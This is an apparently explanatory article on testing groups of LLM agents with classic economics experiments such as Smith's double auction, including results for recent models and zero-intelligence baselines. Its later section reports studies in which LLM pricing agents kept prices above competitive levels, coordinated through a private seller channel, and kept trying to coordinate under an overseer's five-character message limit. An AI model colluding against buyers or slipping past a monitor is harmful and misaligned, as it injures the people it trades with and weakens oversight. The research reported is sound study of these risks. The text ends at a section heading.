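# Classic market and public goods experiments as tests of how groups of AI agents behave

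## What are these experiments, and why run them on AI agents?

Experimental economics studies markets and group decisions by setting up small versions of them under controlled conditions. Participants, often students, trade an imaginary good or decide how much money to put into a common pot. A canonical design is an experiment that economists have run so many times under the same rules that they know both what theory predicts and what people usually do. Since 2023, researchers have been running these experiments with large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in place of the human participants. In this work, an LLM agent is a language model given a prompt (a written instruction) to make repeated decisions in some environment, usually with a record of earlier rounds.

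The designs that matter most for groups of agents are the double auction, the market for an asset of known value, and the public goods game. All three are built using a method that goes back to classroom markets the economist Vernon Smith began running in 1955.

### How an economics experiment is built

*An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith, 1962) describes the procedure. Each buyer received a card showing the most they could pay for one unit of a fictitious good, and each seller received a card showing the least they could accept. These limits are called reservation prices, and nobody saw anyone else's. A buyer with a $2.50 card who bought at $2.10 made 40 cents, and a buyer who found no deal made nothing.

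The experimenter uses the cards to set what the good is worth to each buyer, and can then check whether the going price is the one that theory predicts. Nobody can check this outside the laboratory, where the buyers' values are unknown. Economists call the assigned values induced values, and Smith set out the theory behind the method in *Experimental economics* (1976). *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (Smith, 1980), a later statement of the theory, starts from the assumption that a person with a costless choice takes the option that pays more. Suppose the experimenter promises a buyer R(q) dollars for acquiring q units, with each further unit adding less than the one before. At a market price p the buyer earns R(q) − pq, which is largest where the payment for one more unit has fallen to the price, R′(q) = p. Since the experimenter chose R, the experimenter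 knows how much this buyer should want at every price, without knowing how much the buyer enjoys money.

That argument holds only if the money is real, or at least matters to the participants. Smith paid no cash in the 1962 markets and planned paid ones as the next phase. By 1980, Smith had explained more fully that participants may find trading tiresome or care about what the others earn, and that either motive weakens the experimenter's control over the values. Experimenters respond by making the rewards large relative to the effort, paying a small commission for each trade (five cents in two of Smith's experiments) and keeping each person's payoffs private. Smith did allow for role-play, in which people act as if make-believe profits were real, but warned that the results are then more sensitive to the experimenter, the group and the complexity of the task. An LLM agent is always in roughly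 this position, because it has nothing to spend its earnings on and its motive comes from a prompt.

The trading rules fix what a participant may do, when, and what counts as a deal. They matter as much as the card values. An earlier experimenter, Edward Chamberlin, had let buyers and sellers walk around and haggle in pairs for a single session. Smith had every offer called out to the whole room, and he repeated the market. Trading closed after five to ten minutes, then a new "day" began with the same card values for everyone. Smith could not see how a market would reach equilibrium without some such chance to learn.

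Fixing the values and rules provides two benchmarks, the first of which is the theoretical prediction. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) uses the layout of Smith's first market, in which eleven buyers and eleven sellers hold reservation prices from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. At $2.00, six buyers are willing to buy and six sellers are willing to sell, so $2.00 is the competitive equilibrium, the price at which the quantity wanted equals the quantity offered. The six highest buyer values add up to $15.75 and the six lowest seller costs to $8.25, so the group can gain at most $7.50 from trade. Allocative efficiency is the share of that maximum that the traders realize. The reservation prices alone don't guarantee high efficiency. As Smith pointed out, each buyer could trade with the seller who holds the same number, which would produce eleven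 trades and a total gain of zero.

The other benchmark is the usual outcome with human participants, which does not always match theory. In double auctions, human traders' prices tend to approach the equilibrium within a few periods, so the two benchmarks are nearly the same. In asset markets and public goods games, people typically depart from the standard prediction, so an AI group that matches one benchmark will miss the other.

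### The three designs

In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asks, and a trade occurs when a bid and an ask meet. Any trader may improve on the best standing offer or accept it. In the simplest version, each trader buys or sells one unit per period, then sits out until the next. Most large stock and commodity exchanges use some form of double auction. The experiment tests whether traders who each know only their own price limit can together reach the equilibrium price and make the trades that are worth making.

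In the asset market experiment, people trade shares that pay dividends over many periods. Williams, Suchanek and Smith (1988), in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets*, gave all investors the same dividend, drawn from a known probability distribution, at the end of each of 15 or 30 periods. Porter and Smith, in *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory*, describe the standard version. Traders start with cash and shares and trade under double auction rules for 15 periods. A share's fundamental value is the sum of its expected future dividends. Each share pays 24 cents a period on average, so its fundamental value before period t is $0.24 × (15 − t + 1), which is $3.60 at the start and 24 cents before the last dividend. The experimenter reports this value to everyone before each period to prevent misunderstanding. Traders receive their dividends and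 trading gains in cash at the end. A bubble is a sustained rise of the price above fundamental value. Because the traders know the fundamental value, a bubble in this market cannot come from a lack of information about it.

In a public goods game, which has no prices, each member of a group holds some tokens and decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common project. In the classroom version in CORE Econ's *Experiment 1 Public goods game*, a group has four members, and every token in the project returns 0.4 tokens to each of them. A member who contributes a token therefore gets back only 0.4, while the group as a whole gets 1.6. Suppose everyone starts with 20 tokens. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 32. If three do and the fourth keeps everything, the fourth ends with 44 and the others with 24. If nobody contributes, each stays at 20, which is the outcome theory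 predicts for members who care only about their own payoff. Ledyard opens the survey *Public Goods* with an experiment of this kind and asks whether people are selfish or cooperative when they contribute voluntarily.

All three designs measure group outcomes, which no single participant's answer can reveal. A buyer with a $2.50 card can name a sensible bid, but the market price depends on how all the traders react to one another's offers. Individually sensible conduct can even add up to a bad market. A trader who holds out for one more cent isn't being foolish, but when every trader does it, few deals get made, as happened with agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in the experiment by Struski and colleagues. Similarly, one agent's first contribution to a public good doesn't show whether contributions will decline over ten rounds, because a decline results from several agents responding to what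 the others gave before.

### Learning about people, learning about agents

The first economists to run classic experiments on language models were more interested in people than in the models. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, 2023) proposed using the models as stand-ins for people. Economic theorists have long worked with *homo economicus*, an imagined, perfectly rational person. They give this person a budget, information and preferences, then deduce what the person would do. Horton argued that a language model could serve in a similar way as a *homo silicus*. Its training text includes many people reasoning about what to buy, how to bargain and what wage to ask for, so its responses should contain a good deal of information about how people behave.

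Horton tried the idea on GPT-3, an OpenAI model, with four decision problems. In one, the model judged whether a hardware store may fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm; in another, it chose between ways of splitting money with a second person. All the experiments together cost about $50. Horton compared a prompt such as "you are a libertarian" to the card that gives a laboratory subject a production cost, which linked the work to induced value from the beginning. But the model answered as a single respondent, so the experiments did not test group behavior. Their purpose was to pilot studies cheaply before running them on people, whose behavior would still have to confirm the result. In a footnote, Horton called experiments on language models for their own sake fascinating but a different project.

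The footnote marks a useful distinction between surrogate use, which means running an experiment on AI agents to learn about people, and evaluation use, which means running it to learn about the agents. By August 2024, some researchers were advocating evaluation use. *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (Lu, Aleta and colleagues, 2024) lists the advantages of LLMs over human participants in game experiments, including low cost, fewer ethical problems and the intrinsic value of finding out whether the models can play as people do. When Horton, Filippas and Manning revised the original paper in February 2026, with dozens of newer models in place of GPT-3, they kept its focus on people but called direct study of the models a valuable line of research. The shift also has a practical reason, because companies and individuals now use LLM agents to negotiate, set prices and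 bid, and the agents' behavior in a market has consequences whether or not it resembles human behavior.

The same data can mean opposite things under the two uses. Henning and Camerer (2026), in *Synthetic AI Agents for Experimental Social Science*, discuss an asset market in which six language models received the instructions written for human traders and did not reproduce the human price path. From the surrogate point of view this is a defect, and their next step is to adjust the prompts until the agents look more human. For someone who wants to know what such agents would do in a market, the unadjusted behavior is the finding, and tuning it away would destroy the evidence. (Tuning is harmless for evaluation only if the agents people actually deploy carry the same prompt.)

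Struski and colleagues, writing in September 2026, state the evaluation aim most explicitly. They study the agents themselves, whereas older computer simulations of economies used agents to learn about the economy. They call the property they test market-institution alignment. Agents are aligned with a market institution, such as the double auction, if they can achieve the outcomes that the institution delivers for people. Alignment in AI research usually concerns whether a system does what its designers or users want, but an agent may pursue profit for its user as instructed and the market may still fail to bring buyers and sellers together. Because market-institution alignment depends on both the agents and the market's rules, a failure can be repaired by changing the agents or by organizing the market differently for them, a possibility that Struski and colleagues raise. In their tests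 of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, they found partial alignment at best.

The definition fits the double auction well because people do so well in it. It is less clear what the definition would require in an asset market, where inexperienced people often produce a bubble. Presumably nobody wants agents to be aligned with that outcome, so researchers would have to judge them by the theoretical benchmark or by the institution's purpose instead.

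### How to port an experiment

Adapting a human experiment for LLM agents takes a fairly standard set of substitutions, which the study by Struski and colleagues shows clearly.

The instructions and the card become a prompt. Each agent reads whether it is a buyer or a seller, that its profit is the difference between its reservation price and the price it trades at, and that its goal is to maximize that profit. The prompt also includes the trading rules and the numbers of buyers, sellers and rounds, but not the equilibrium price or any other trader's reservation price.

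People in Smith's classroom remembered the previous trading period, but a language model retains nothing from one call to the next unless the program supplies it as text. In some experiments, the program sends the agent the same kinds of information at every turn: the history of offers and trades in the market, the history of its own actions and their outcomes, the current best bid and ask, and its reservation price. Other experimenters have the agent write notes or plans for itself to use in later turns. An agent with a full record has better recall than any human trader, while an agent with notes has only what it chose to write down.

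When these experiments are run on AI agents, the program calls the agents one at a time, even where people would act simultaneously. In Smith's market, any trader could raise a hand at any moment. In the AI version, the program randomly picks an agent that has not yet traded in the round and asks whether it will make an offer and at what price. If the offer meets the best one on the other side, a trade happens at once. If it only improves on the best offer on its own side, it becomes the new standing offer. Otherwise, it has no effect. The program repeats this up to 300 times a round for five rounds, so one run of the market takes at most 1,500 calls. Simultaneous choice is easier to reproduce in public goods games. The program can ask the members one after another, withhold their answers until all are in, and then compute everyone's payoff, which preserves the simultaneous choice exactly.

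Finally, the experimenter repeats the experiment, because models answer with some randomness and the order of the queue is random. Struski and colleagues ran each market ten times with each model and averaged the results.

Some of these substitutions change the experiment. Human traders choose when to speak, but an agent has to wait until the program calls on it. Smith closed a trading period after the last calls, once offers had stopped leading to deals, while the agent version can end at its 300-turn cap when profitable trades are still possible.

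### The case for using them as tests, and the doubts

Many tests of AI agents in economic settings use custom-built environments, such as a simulated business, where it can be hard to tell what a score means or whether it depends on a quirk of the design. A classic experiment has an exact answer to compare results with. In the market described above, a group of agents that realizes $6.00 of gains has an efficiency of 80 percent, which requires no subjective judgment to calculate. Researchers have also run these experiments with people for decades, so they can check whether 80 percent is poor by human standards.

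Using AI agents also makes experiments cheaper and easier to control. The experimenter pays for little beyond model calls, can rerun a market with one sentence of the instructions changed, and can give every trader the same underlying model or a different one. Experiments can also be larger and longer than is practical with people; Henning and Camerer mention groups of 250 or a million agents and markets of 1,000 periods. Control over motives is less certain, because an instruction to maximize profit replaces the cash that Smith relied on, and the experimenter has to check that the agents follow it.

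There are several reasons to doubt what these experiments show about AI agents. Models may have seen the experiments, the theory and the results in their training data, so they could be recalling a textbook outcome. Small changes in wording, memory or the order of calls may change the outcome, so the result may depend on the set-up as much as on the model. Some findings about humans are also unsettled, especially on public goods, where Ledyard concluded that "nothing is known for sure." Patterns found in the laboratory may not carry over to real markets. Smith called this carry-over parallelism and thought only field evidence could settle whether it holds. Developers also replace models so quickly that a careful study may describe agents that few people still use.

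## Do AI traders find the competitive price in a double auction?

Human traders usually find the competitive price within a few trading periods. In the first of Smith's classroom markets, which researchers have rebuilt for language models, the equilibrium was six trades per period at $2.00. The group made five trades in the first period, at an average of $1.80. By the third period the average was $2.02, and it stayed within three cents of equilibrium from then on. Prices ranged only from $1.70 to $2.25 over the whole session.

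Smith reported ten tests, with different cards and sometimes different rules, and prices moved strongly toward equilibrium in eight of them. The seventh test shows most clearly how this happens. At its equilibrium price of $3.40, sellers stood to gain far more than buyers, and several low-cost sellers sold cheaply at first. The average price in the first period was $2.12, but later trades in that period went for much more, and those sellers could hear how much more they might have got. Over the next five periods, the average rose to $2.91, $3.23, $3.32, $3.33 and $3.34. The traders were learning from one another's deals, which an LLM agent would have to do from a written market history.

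In one of the other two tests, every seller held the same $3.10 card. The sellers refused to go that low, and the price settled about 20 cents higher. Smith then ran the same market with real payoffs and a five-cent commission per trade, and by the third period every trade was at $3.10. In the other test, only sellers could call out prices, and this market most clearly failed to converge of the ten. So even with people, the result depends on the rules and on whether traders think a barely profitable trade is worth making.

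Economists have long documented this convergence, but Pennanen (2026) writes in *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets* that it has lacked a theoretical explanation. The paper offers one for traders who bid their true values. Real traders have good reason not to; in Smith's illustration, a buyer with a $2.50 card opens at $1.00. Theory therefore gave little assurance that AI traders would find the equilibrium.

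### Two ways to score a market

Smith measured convergence with a coefficient called α, which later papers also call price dispersion:

α = 100 × σ₀ / P₀, where σ₀ = √[(1/n) Σ (pᵢ − P₀)²]

Here P₀ is the equilibrium price, n is the number of trades and pᵢ is the price of each trade. An ordinary standard deviation measures distance from the average price, while σ₀ measures distance from equilibrium. If the equilibrium is $2.00 and every trade takes place at $2.40, the standard deviation is zero but α is 20, a poor score. At that equilibrium, each point of α equals two cents. In the first test, the group's α fell from 11.8 to 3.5 over five periods, so its typical error fell from 24 cents to 7 cents.

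For this market, the formula for allocative efficiency is:

E = 100 × Σ (v − c) / 7.50

For each trade, v is the buyer's reservation price and c is the seller's. The most this group can gain is $7.50. The formula doesn't include the price because every cent a buyer saves is a cent the seller loses, so the total gain depends only on who trades.

Matching the highest-value buyer with the lowest-cost seller, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on, gives six pairs with gains of $2.50, $2.00, $1.50, $1.00, $0.50 and zero, for a total of $7.50. If the $3.25 buyer and the $0.75 seller both fail to trade, the group loses a third of that total. If the $2.00 buyer and the $2.00 seller fail to trade, the group loses nothing, so the other five trades are enough for full efficiency. Six trades can still be inefficient if the $1.75 buyer gets a unit instead of the $3.25 buyer, which reduces the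 gains by $1.50 and efficiency to 80 percent.

A market can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Five trades at exactly $2.00 give a perfect α of zero, but efficiency is only 67 percent if the pair that doesn't trade is the most valuable one.

Smith did not calculate efficiency, but the published table counts the trades made by people who would not trade at equilibrium. In the fifth period of the first test, none of the six trades involved such people, so the right six buyers and six sellers traded and the market realized the full $7.50 in possible gains. In the fourth period, one buyer and one seller who should have stayed out both traded. This reduced the gains by at least 50 cents, so efficiency was at most 93 percent.

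### What random traders achieve

High efficiency does not prove that the traders are skilled. In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder ran double auctions with computer programs that named random prices. These "zero-intelligence" traders have no memory and no goal. In the constrained version, their only rule is never to name a price that would bring a loss. A buyer assigned a value of $2.50 bids a random price between the bottom of the permitted range and $2.50, and a seller asks a random price between its cost and the top of the range.

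Gode and Sunder ran five markets with different cards. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (Niu and Parsons, 2009) reproduces their efficiency figures. Across the five markets, average efficiency ranged from 97.1 to 99.9 percent for the constrained random traders and from 90.2 to 100 percent for people. Without the no-loss rule, the random traders' efficiency ranged from 48.8 to 90 percent.

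The auction itself influences who trades first. A buyer with a high reservation price draws its bids from a wider range, so it tends to bid higher, and a higher bid is more likely to meet a seller's ask. The buyers who value the good most and the sellers with the lowest costs therefore tend to trade early and leave. As they leave, the range of possible prices narrows toward the equilibrium.

Markets of traders who bid at random but never trade at a loss give a null baseline for any claim about AI agents. An LLM market with 90 percent efficiency may perform worse than that baseline.

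Random traders still fall short of people in some ways. Niu and Parsons note that random traders' prices vary more and don't improve from one day to the next. Gode and Sunder found that individual random traders' profits were also further from the theoretical profits than human traders' were, according to *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021). Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that random traders' average price is near equilibrium when the supply and demand curves are about equally steep, but may not be otherwise. Cliff (2008), in *Market-Based Systems*, explains the intuition that a trade needs a random bid to meet a random ask, and when supply and demand mirror each other, the prices at which this can happen are spread evenly on both sides of the equilibrium, so the errors cancel.

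The market that researchers rebuilt for LLMs has this symmetry, so an average price near $2.00 is weak evidence that its traders found the competitive price. A steady fall in α from round to round is better evidence, because random traders do not produce it.

A very simple program can do that sort of learning. Cliff and Bruten gave each random trader a profit margin and a simple rule for adjusting it, raising it when a rival gets a better price and lowering it when others make deals that the trader would have missed. This brought the results significantly closer to human ones. Niu and Parsons report that in 2001 IBM researchers put refined versions of this program and another into markets with people, and the programs earned about 20 percent more. So the double auction isn't especially hard for software, even if language models have trouble with it.

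Gode and Sunder's result also depends on their random traders being able to keep drawing new offers. LiCalzi and Pellizzari, in *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling*, removed this ability and found that avoiding losses was no longer enough to make the market efficient. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* likewise traces the original result to an unnoticed assumption about the trading protocol. The 97 percent figure is only a rough guide for markets with other rules, so a proper baseline needs random traders run under the same market setup as the agents.

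### Language models in Smith's market

In an early attempt, Jia and Yuan (2024), *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*, gave the card values from the first test to 22 separate ChatGPT-4.0 sessions and reported one series of five rounds. Four rounds had six trades and one had five. Average prices ranged from $2.02 to $2.20, and α was 4.17, 20.00, 11.33, 11.83 and 2.67 in successive rounds. Jia and Yuan concluded that the model could not reach equilibrium because it did not learn from earlier rounds. Their results seem better than that, since α was lower in the last round than in the last round of the human market. But a single series is not enough to distinguish a trend from noise, and the model is now only of historical interest.

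Struski and colleagues used more recent models and ran all 22 traders in each market on the same model. The table compares the averages over ten runs with the single human session from 1962.

| Measure | Traders | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trades (equilibrium: 6) | People, 1962 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| | GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
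| | GPT-5.4 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Average price (equilibrium: $2.00) | People, 1962 | $1.80 | $1.86 | $2.02 | $2.03 | $2.03 |
| | GPT-5.4 mini | $2.33 | $2.29 | $2.20 | $2.19 | $2.13 |
| | GPT-5.4 | $2.00 | $1.87 | $1.96 | $2.13 | $1.82 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | $1.94 | $2.26 | $2.18 | $2.26 | $2.24 |
| Price dispersion (α) | People, 1962 | 11.8 | 8.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
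| | GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6 | 18.2 | 12.6 | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 22.1 | 18.6 | 18.8 | 15.6 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 20.6 | 25.7 | 20.9 | 28.1 |
| Efficiency | GPT-5.4 mini | 79% | 86% | 89% | 89% | 91% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 47% | 59% | 56% | 36% | 67% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 70% | 66% | 58% | 72% |

None of the three models reached the equilibrium, and their prices were more scattered than those of human traders in every round. GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest model, came closest. Its typical pricing error fell from 55 cents to 23 cents, an improvement that random traders do not show. Yet its best efficiency, 91 percent, was lower than every score by constrained random traders in Gode and Sunder's markets.

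The average price is a poor measure of how well this market works. In GPT-5.4's first round, the price averaged exactly $2.00, but the traders realized less than half of the available gains from trade.

Gemini 3.1 Pro started with the highest efficiency of the three models and then got worse, whereas people get better. Its markets averaged 5.4 trades in the first round, and five trades between the right buyers and sellers are enough to earn the full $7.50. Most of the 17 percent lost in that round was therefore probably lost because the wrong agents traded. In later rounds, the number of trades also fell.

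The human column shows results from one class of students, and other classes did worse. In Smith's other tests, α in the last period before any change of cards or rules ranged from 0.6 to 13.2. Although the cards were different, GPT-5.4 mini's final α of 11.7 is within that range, while the final values for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are outside it.

### Why so few deals get made

Struski and colleagues traced the failures to how the agents bargain. A run typically opens with an agent posting an offer that would earn it a decent profit. Other agents then improve on it, nearly always by one cent. This is the lowest-cost way to hold the best offer on their side of the market, but a rival can retake the lead with another one-cent improvement, and the gap between the best bid and the best ask (the spread) hardly changes. A trade happens when an agent "crosses the spread" by accepting the price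 on the other side.

The models differed in how wide a spread they would cross. Agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro crossed spreads of about 50 cents on average, while those running on GPT-5.4 mostly waited until the spread was close to zero. With GPT-5.4 mini, buyers crossed at around 25 cents and sellers mostly waited.

Waiting for the spread to close limits how many deals fit in a round. Closing a $1.00 spread in one-cent steps takes about 100 successful offers, so a 300-turn round would have room for three deals if each began with a spread that wide. GPT-5.4 averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 deals per round.

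Crossing a wide spread early also has a drawback because it scatters prices. Each trade takes place at the standing price, so with a bid of $1.75 and an ask of $2.25, the price is $2.25 if a buyer accepts the ask and $1.75 if a seller accepts the bid. This fits Gemini 3.1 Pro's high α, but it doesn't explain the drop in its number of trades.

The opening offer also strongly influenced agents on the other side of the market. In the GPT-5.4 markets, almost every agent that opened for the second side offered its own reservation price, which gave away its whole profit at once. A buyer responding to a seller's first ask, for example, could have started with a low bid and raised it later. In some GPT-5.4 mini runs, the side that moved first opened at its reservation price instead. It is hard to see a consistent bargaining strategy in GPT-5.4's behavior, because the agents concede everything in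 the first offer and then bargain over single cents.

The researchers could see the reasoning of only one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its agents used words such as "strategic" and "maximize" more often when they were improving their offers in small steps, and "immediate", "waiting" and "secure" more often when they crossed the spread. This suggests that they focused on profit at first and on completing the deal later. Struski and colleagues consider this only suggestive, because written reasoning may not reflect what drives a decision.

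This helps explain why the smallest model did best. Sellers running on GPT-5.4 mini conceded as little as GPT-5.4's agents, with more than 90 percent of their improvements worth one cent. But nearly 40 percent of the buyers' improvements were larger than 25 cents, so they reached deals before the turns ran out. These larger concessions probably also explain why the price stayed above $2.00 in every round. On this reading, GPT-5.4 mini came closest to equilibrium because half of its traders gave up their margins more readily, and its size may have nothing to do with it. Struski and colleagues warn that they did not design the experiment to test the effect of size, and they have only one pair of models from the same family. They also mention that Wang, Xu and Zhang found in 2025 that larger models trade less like people.

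In 1990, researchers entered 30 trading programs in a double auction tournament at the Santa Fe Institute. The winner was a very simple program that stayed silent until the bid and the ask were close, then took the deal. It did well because other programs did the haggling. Niu and Parsons report that in follow-up simulations where successful strategies spread, efficiency fell once these waiting programs became the majority. Cliff says they free-ride on other traders and do poorly against copies of themselves. GPT-5.4's agents did post offers, but they also left it to others to close the gap between bid and ask, and all the other traders in their market were copies of GPT-5.4.

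### Is the clock to blame?

One could object that the 300-turn cap cuts the agents off. Until they reach it, an agent that waits risks only losing the deal to somebody else. The instructions mention a cap on orders but not its size. The market history does number the turns, so from the second round on an agent could have worked out roughly where the previous round stopped. There is no sign in GPT-5.4's trade counts that it did.

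Smith's traders had a clearer signal that trading was about to end, because they heard last calls before each close. Jia and Yuan copied these calls with up to three reminders, and their much weaker model completed five or six trades in every round. This suggests that the way a round ends affects trading, but the two LLM studies differ in too many ways for the comparison to be conclusive.

Struski and colleagues accept that a higher cap could increase the number of trades. They reply that speed is part of the result, because a market that takes longer to reach equilibrium loses gains from trade until it gets there, and its price is a less reliable signal in the meantime. This is a good answer for comparing models, because GPT-5.4 mini had the same 300 turns as GPT-5.4 and made nearly twice as many trades.

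The number of turns is less useful for comparing AI traders with people, because nobody knows how many turns Smith's human market needed. Smith lacked the staff to write down offers that did not lead to a deal, so the record of his first test contains only completed trades. Whether slowness matters in practice also depends on how long each turn takes. If agents can exchange a thousand offers in a few seconds, a market that needs 600 turns may be usable.

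A higher cap on turns would have let GPT-5.4 finish more deals, but it would not have changed the prices of deals already made. Gemini 3.1 Pro's prices were further from equilibrium in the fifth round than in the first, with a typical error of 56 cents. The evidence that LLM agents fail to learn the competitive price is therefore stronger for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the main finding for GPT-5.4 is that its agents are slow to trade.

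Several inexpensive experiments would help separate the two. Researchers could raise the cap, tell the agents how many turns remain, add a final call or charge a small fee for each turn spent waiting. They could also try the five-cent commission that got the stubborn sellers to trade in 1962. If it got GPT-5.4 to trade too, the problem would lie in how the agents value a marginal deal, and whoever runs the market could fix it.

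The most important missing test is a run with zero-intelligence traders, which bid and ask at random. No published study appears to have run them in the market that Struski and colleagues built, although the code is public and random traders cost almost nothing to run. The cap would probably affect such traders much less. Facing an ask of $1.75, a buyer who bids at random between zero and $3.25 bids enough to trade 46 percent of the time (1.50 / 3.25). If random traders scored above 95 percent under these rules, the market would work well without any thought, and all three models would have made it worse. If they scored 70 percent, the rules would be the problem, and GPT-5.4 mini's 91 percent would look good.

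The nearest published comparison is *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026), which tests LLM bidders against random bidders and a simple learning algorithm in repeated auctions between neighbors trading electricity. Its auction rules are different, so it doesn't measure how close AI traders come to the competitive price in a double auction. The lack of that measurement also weakens claims that AI traders collude. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) studies collusion using GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but a price above equilibrium is poor evidence of collusion if agents that are not colluding also miss the equilibrium.

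All three models in the main study date from early 2026 or before, and no published run of Smith's market appears to use a model released since mid-2026. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) uses a newer design without a clock. Three buyers and three sellers each submit one sealed price, the program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks, and each pair trades at the midpoint of their prices. Agents can't change their offers a cent at a time or wait for someone else to give in. But with only one round, they also can't learn from earlier prices, which is how the people in 1962 reached $2.00.

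## When AI sellers keep prices high, are they colluding?

Sellers collude when they coordinate to keep prices above the competitive level. An experimenter can test for this by running the same double auction with and without a channel where sellers can exchange messages that buyers cannot read. If prices or bargaining differ, the messages may help explain the difference. Nobody tells the agents to collude, so a firm using them might not know if they were colluding.

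### Two sellers who cannot talk

This research began with a simpler market, in which a formula stands in for the buyers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), sellers set prices using Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps updating its estimate of how profitable each price is. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without exchanging messages. When one cut its price, the other punished it by lowering its own price for a while, then gradually returned to the high price.

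In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for two firms in the same market in each of 300 periods. Each firm's agent received both firms' past prices, its own sales and profit, and notes it had written earlier. Neither agent was given the demand formula or told that its rival was a computer program.

With a unit cost of 1, the competitive benchmark is a price of 1.47, the Nash equilibrium of a single period, at which neither firm can gain by changing only its own price. A single owner of both firms would charge 1.92. Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts, both of which gave long-run profit as the goal. The first included a warning against actions that undermine profitability, and the second included a statement that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. The second prompt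 led to an average price of 1.69, and the first led to higher prices, sometimes above 1.92.

The agents' notes sometimes mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose its price again. The price rose by 0.039 on average, so the notes did have an effect, but a small one.

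The result also holds in newer models. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the first prompt with GPT-5.2 and got an average price of 1.79, about 70 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found the same gap between the two prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1, though its prices were further from the monopoly level than GPT-4's.

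Whether high prices among AI sellers count as collusion depends partly on the definition. Fish and colleagues define it broadly, as any above-competitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design, so a high price is enough. A later study of double auctions also required coordination.

### Five sellers with a private channel

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal and colleagues set up a market of five LLM buyers and five LLM sellers. Each lot of metal costs a seller $80 and is worth $100 to a buyer. In each of 30 rounds, every agent can post one price. The program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks, and each matched pair trades at the average of its two prices. Because opening offers strongly influenced what followed, the program supplied random opening bids of $80 to $85 and asks of $95 to $100.

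In ten sessions, sellers could send one message per round to all the other sellers, and in another ten they could not. The prompt did not say what the channel was for, though the researchers expected a capable model to take its presence as a nudge. A second model, GPT-4.1 mini, read each seller's private reasoning (but not its messages) and scored it for coordination from 1 to 4.

Other treatments changed the sellers' models or put the sellers under pressure. In one, an overseer model read the sellers' messages and could limit them to five characters if it detected collusion. In another, the chief executive sent a note threatening to decommission sellers that failed to keep healthy margins.

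| Sellers | Average trade price (95% interval) | Sellers' total profit | Trades implied, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, with channel | $90.52 (88.06–92.87) | $451 | about 45 |
| GPT-4.1, no channel | $87.71 (86.18–89.69) | $613 | about 80 |
| GPT-4.1, with buyers on both models | $91.44 (89.57–93.22) | $603 | about 55 |
| Three GPT-4.1, two Claude 3.7 Sonnet, same buyers | $89.37 (87.82–90.97) | $638 | about 70 |
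| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, same buyers | $88.63 (86.33–90.97) | $536 | about 60 |
| GPT-4.1, with channel and overseer | $86.24 (85.15–87.30) | $365 | about 60 |
| GPT-4.1, with channel and threat | $96.26 (95.84–96.60) | $378 | about 25 |
| GPT-4.1, with channel, overseer and threat | $96.16 (95.65–96.55) | $450 | about 30 |

The last column is a rough estimate, obtained by dividing total profit by the average margin over the $80 cost.

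With the channel, sellers got higher coordination scores and asked higher prices, and their asks became more similar over time. Without it, their asks were no longer above $90 after the first ten rounds. The effect on actual trade prices is less certain. The average was $2.81 higher with the channel, but the published intervals imply a margin of error of about $3.

The sellers also earned less when they could talk, though a cartel would be expected to earn more. The estimated trade counts suggest that the sellers held out for higher prices together, but the buyers didn't accept often enough to make up for the lost sales. Every trade in this market creates $20 of gains no matter who makes it, so allocative efficiency is the share of the 150 possible trades that take place. By these estimates, it was roughly 50 percent without the channel and 30 percent with it.

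Agrawal and colleagues conclude that mixed groups of sellers are not always less prone to collude than groups running on one model. The mixed group earned the most, but its profit interval ($452 to $812) covers most of the interval for each single-model group, so the data don't establish whether mixing models helps buyers. Claude sellers were more willing than GPT-4.1 sellers to lower their asks to get a deal.

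The threat had the largest effect, raising the average price by $5.74. But the note said management was tracking the average price of the sellers' trades, which gave each seller a reason to hold out for higher prices even if it ignored the others, a possibility Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge. The overseer lowered prices by $4.28, although some sellers still tried to coordinate within the five-character limit, with messages such as "wait".

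### What the messages show

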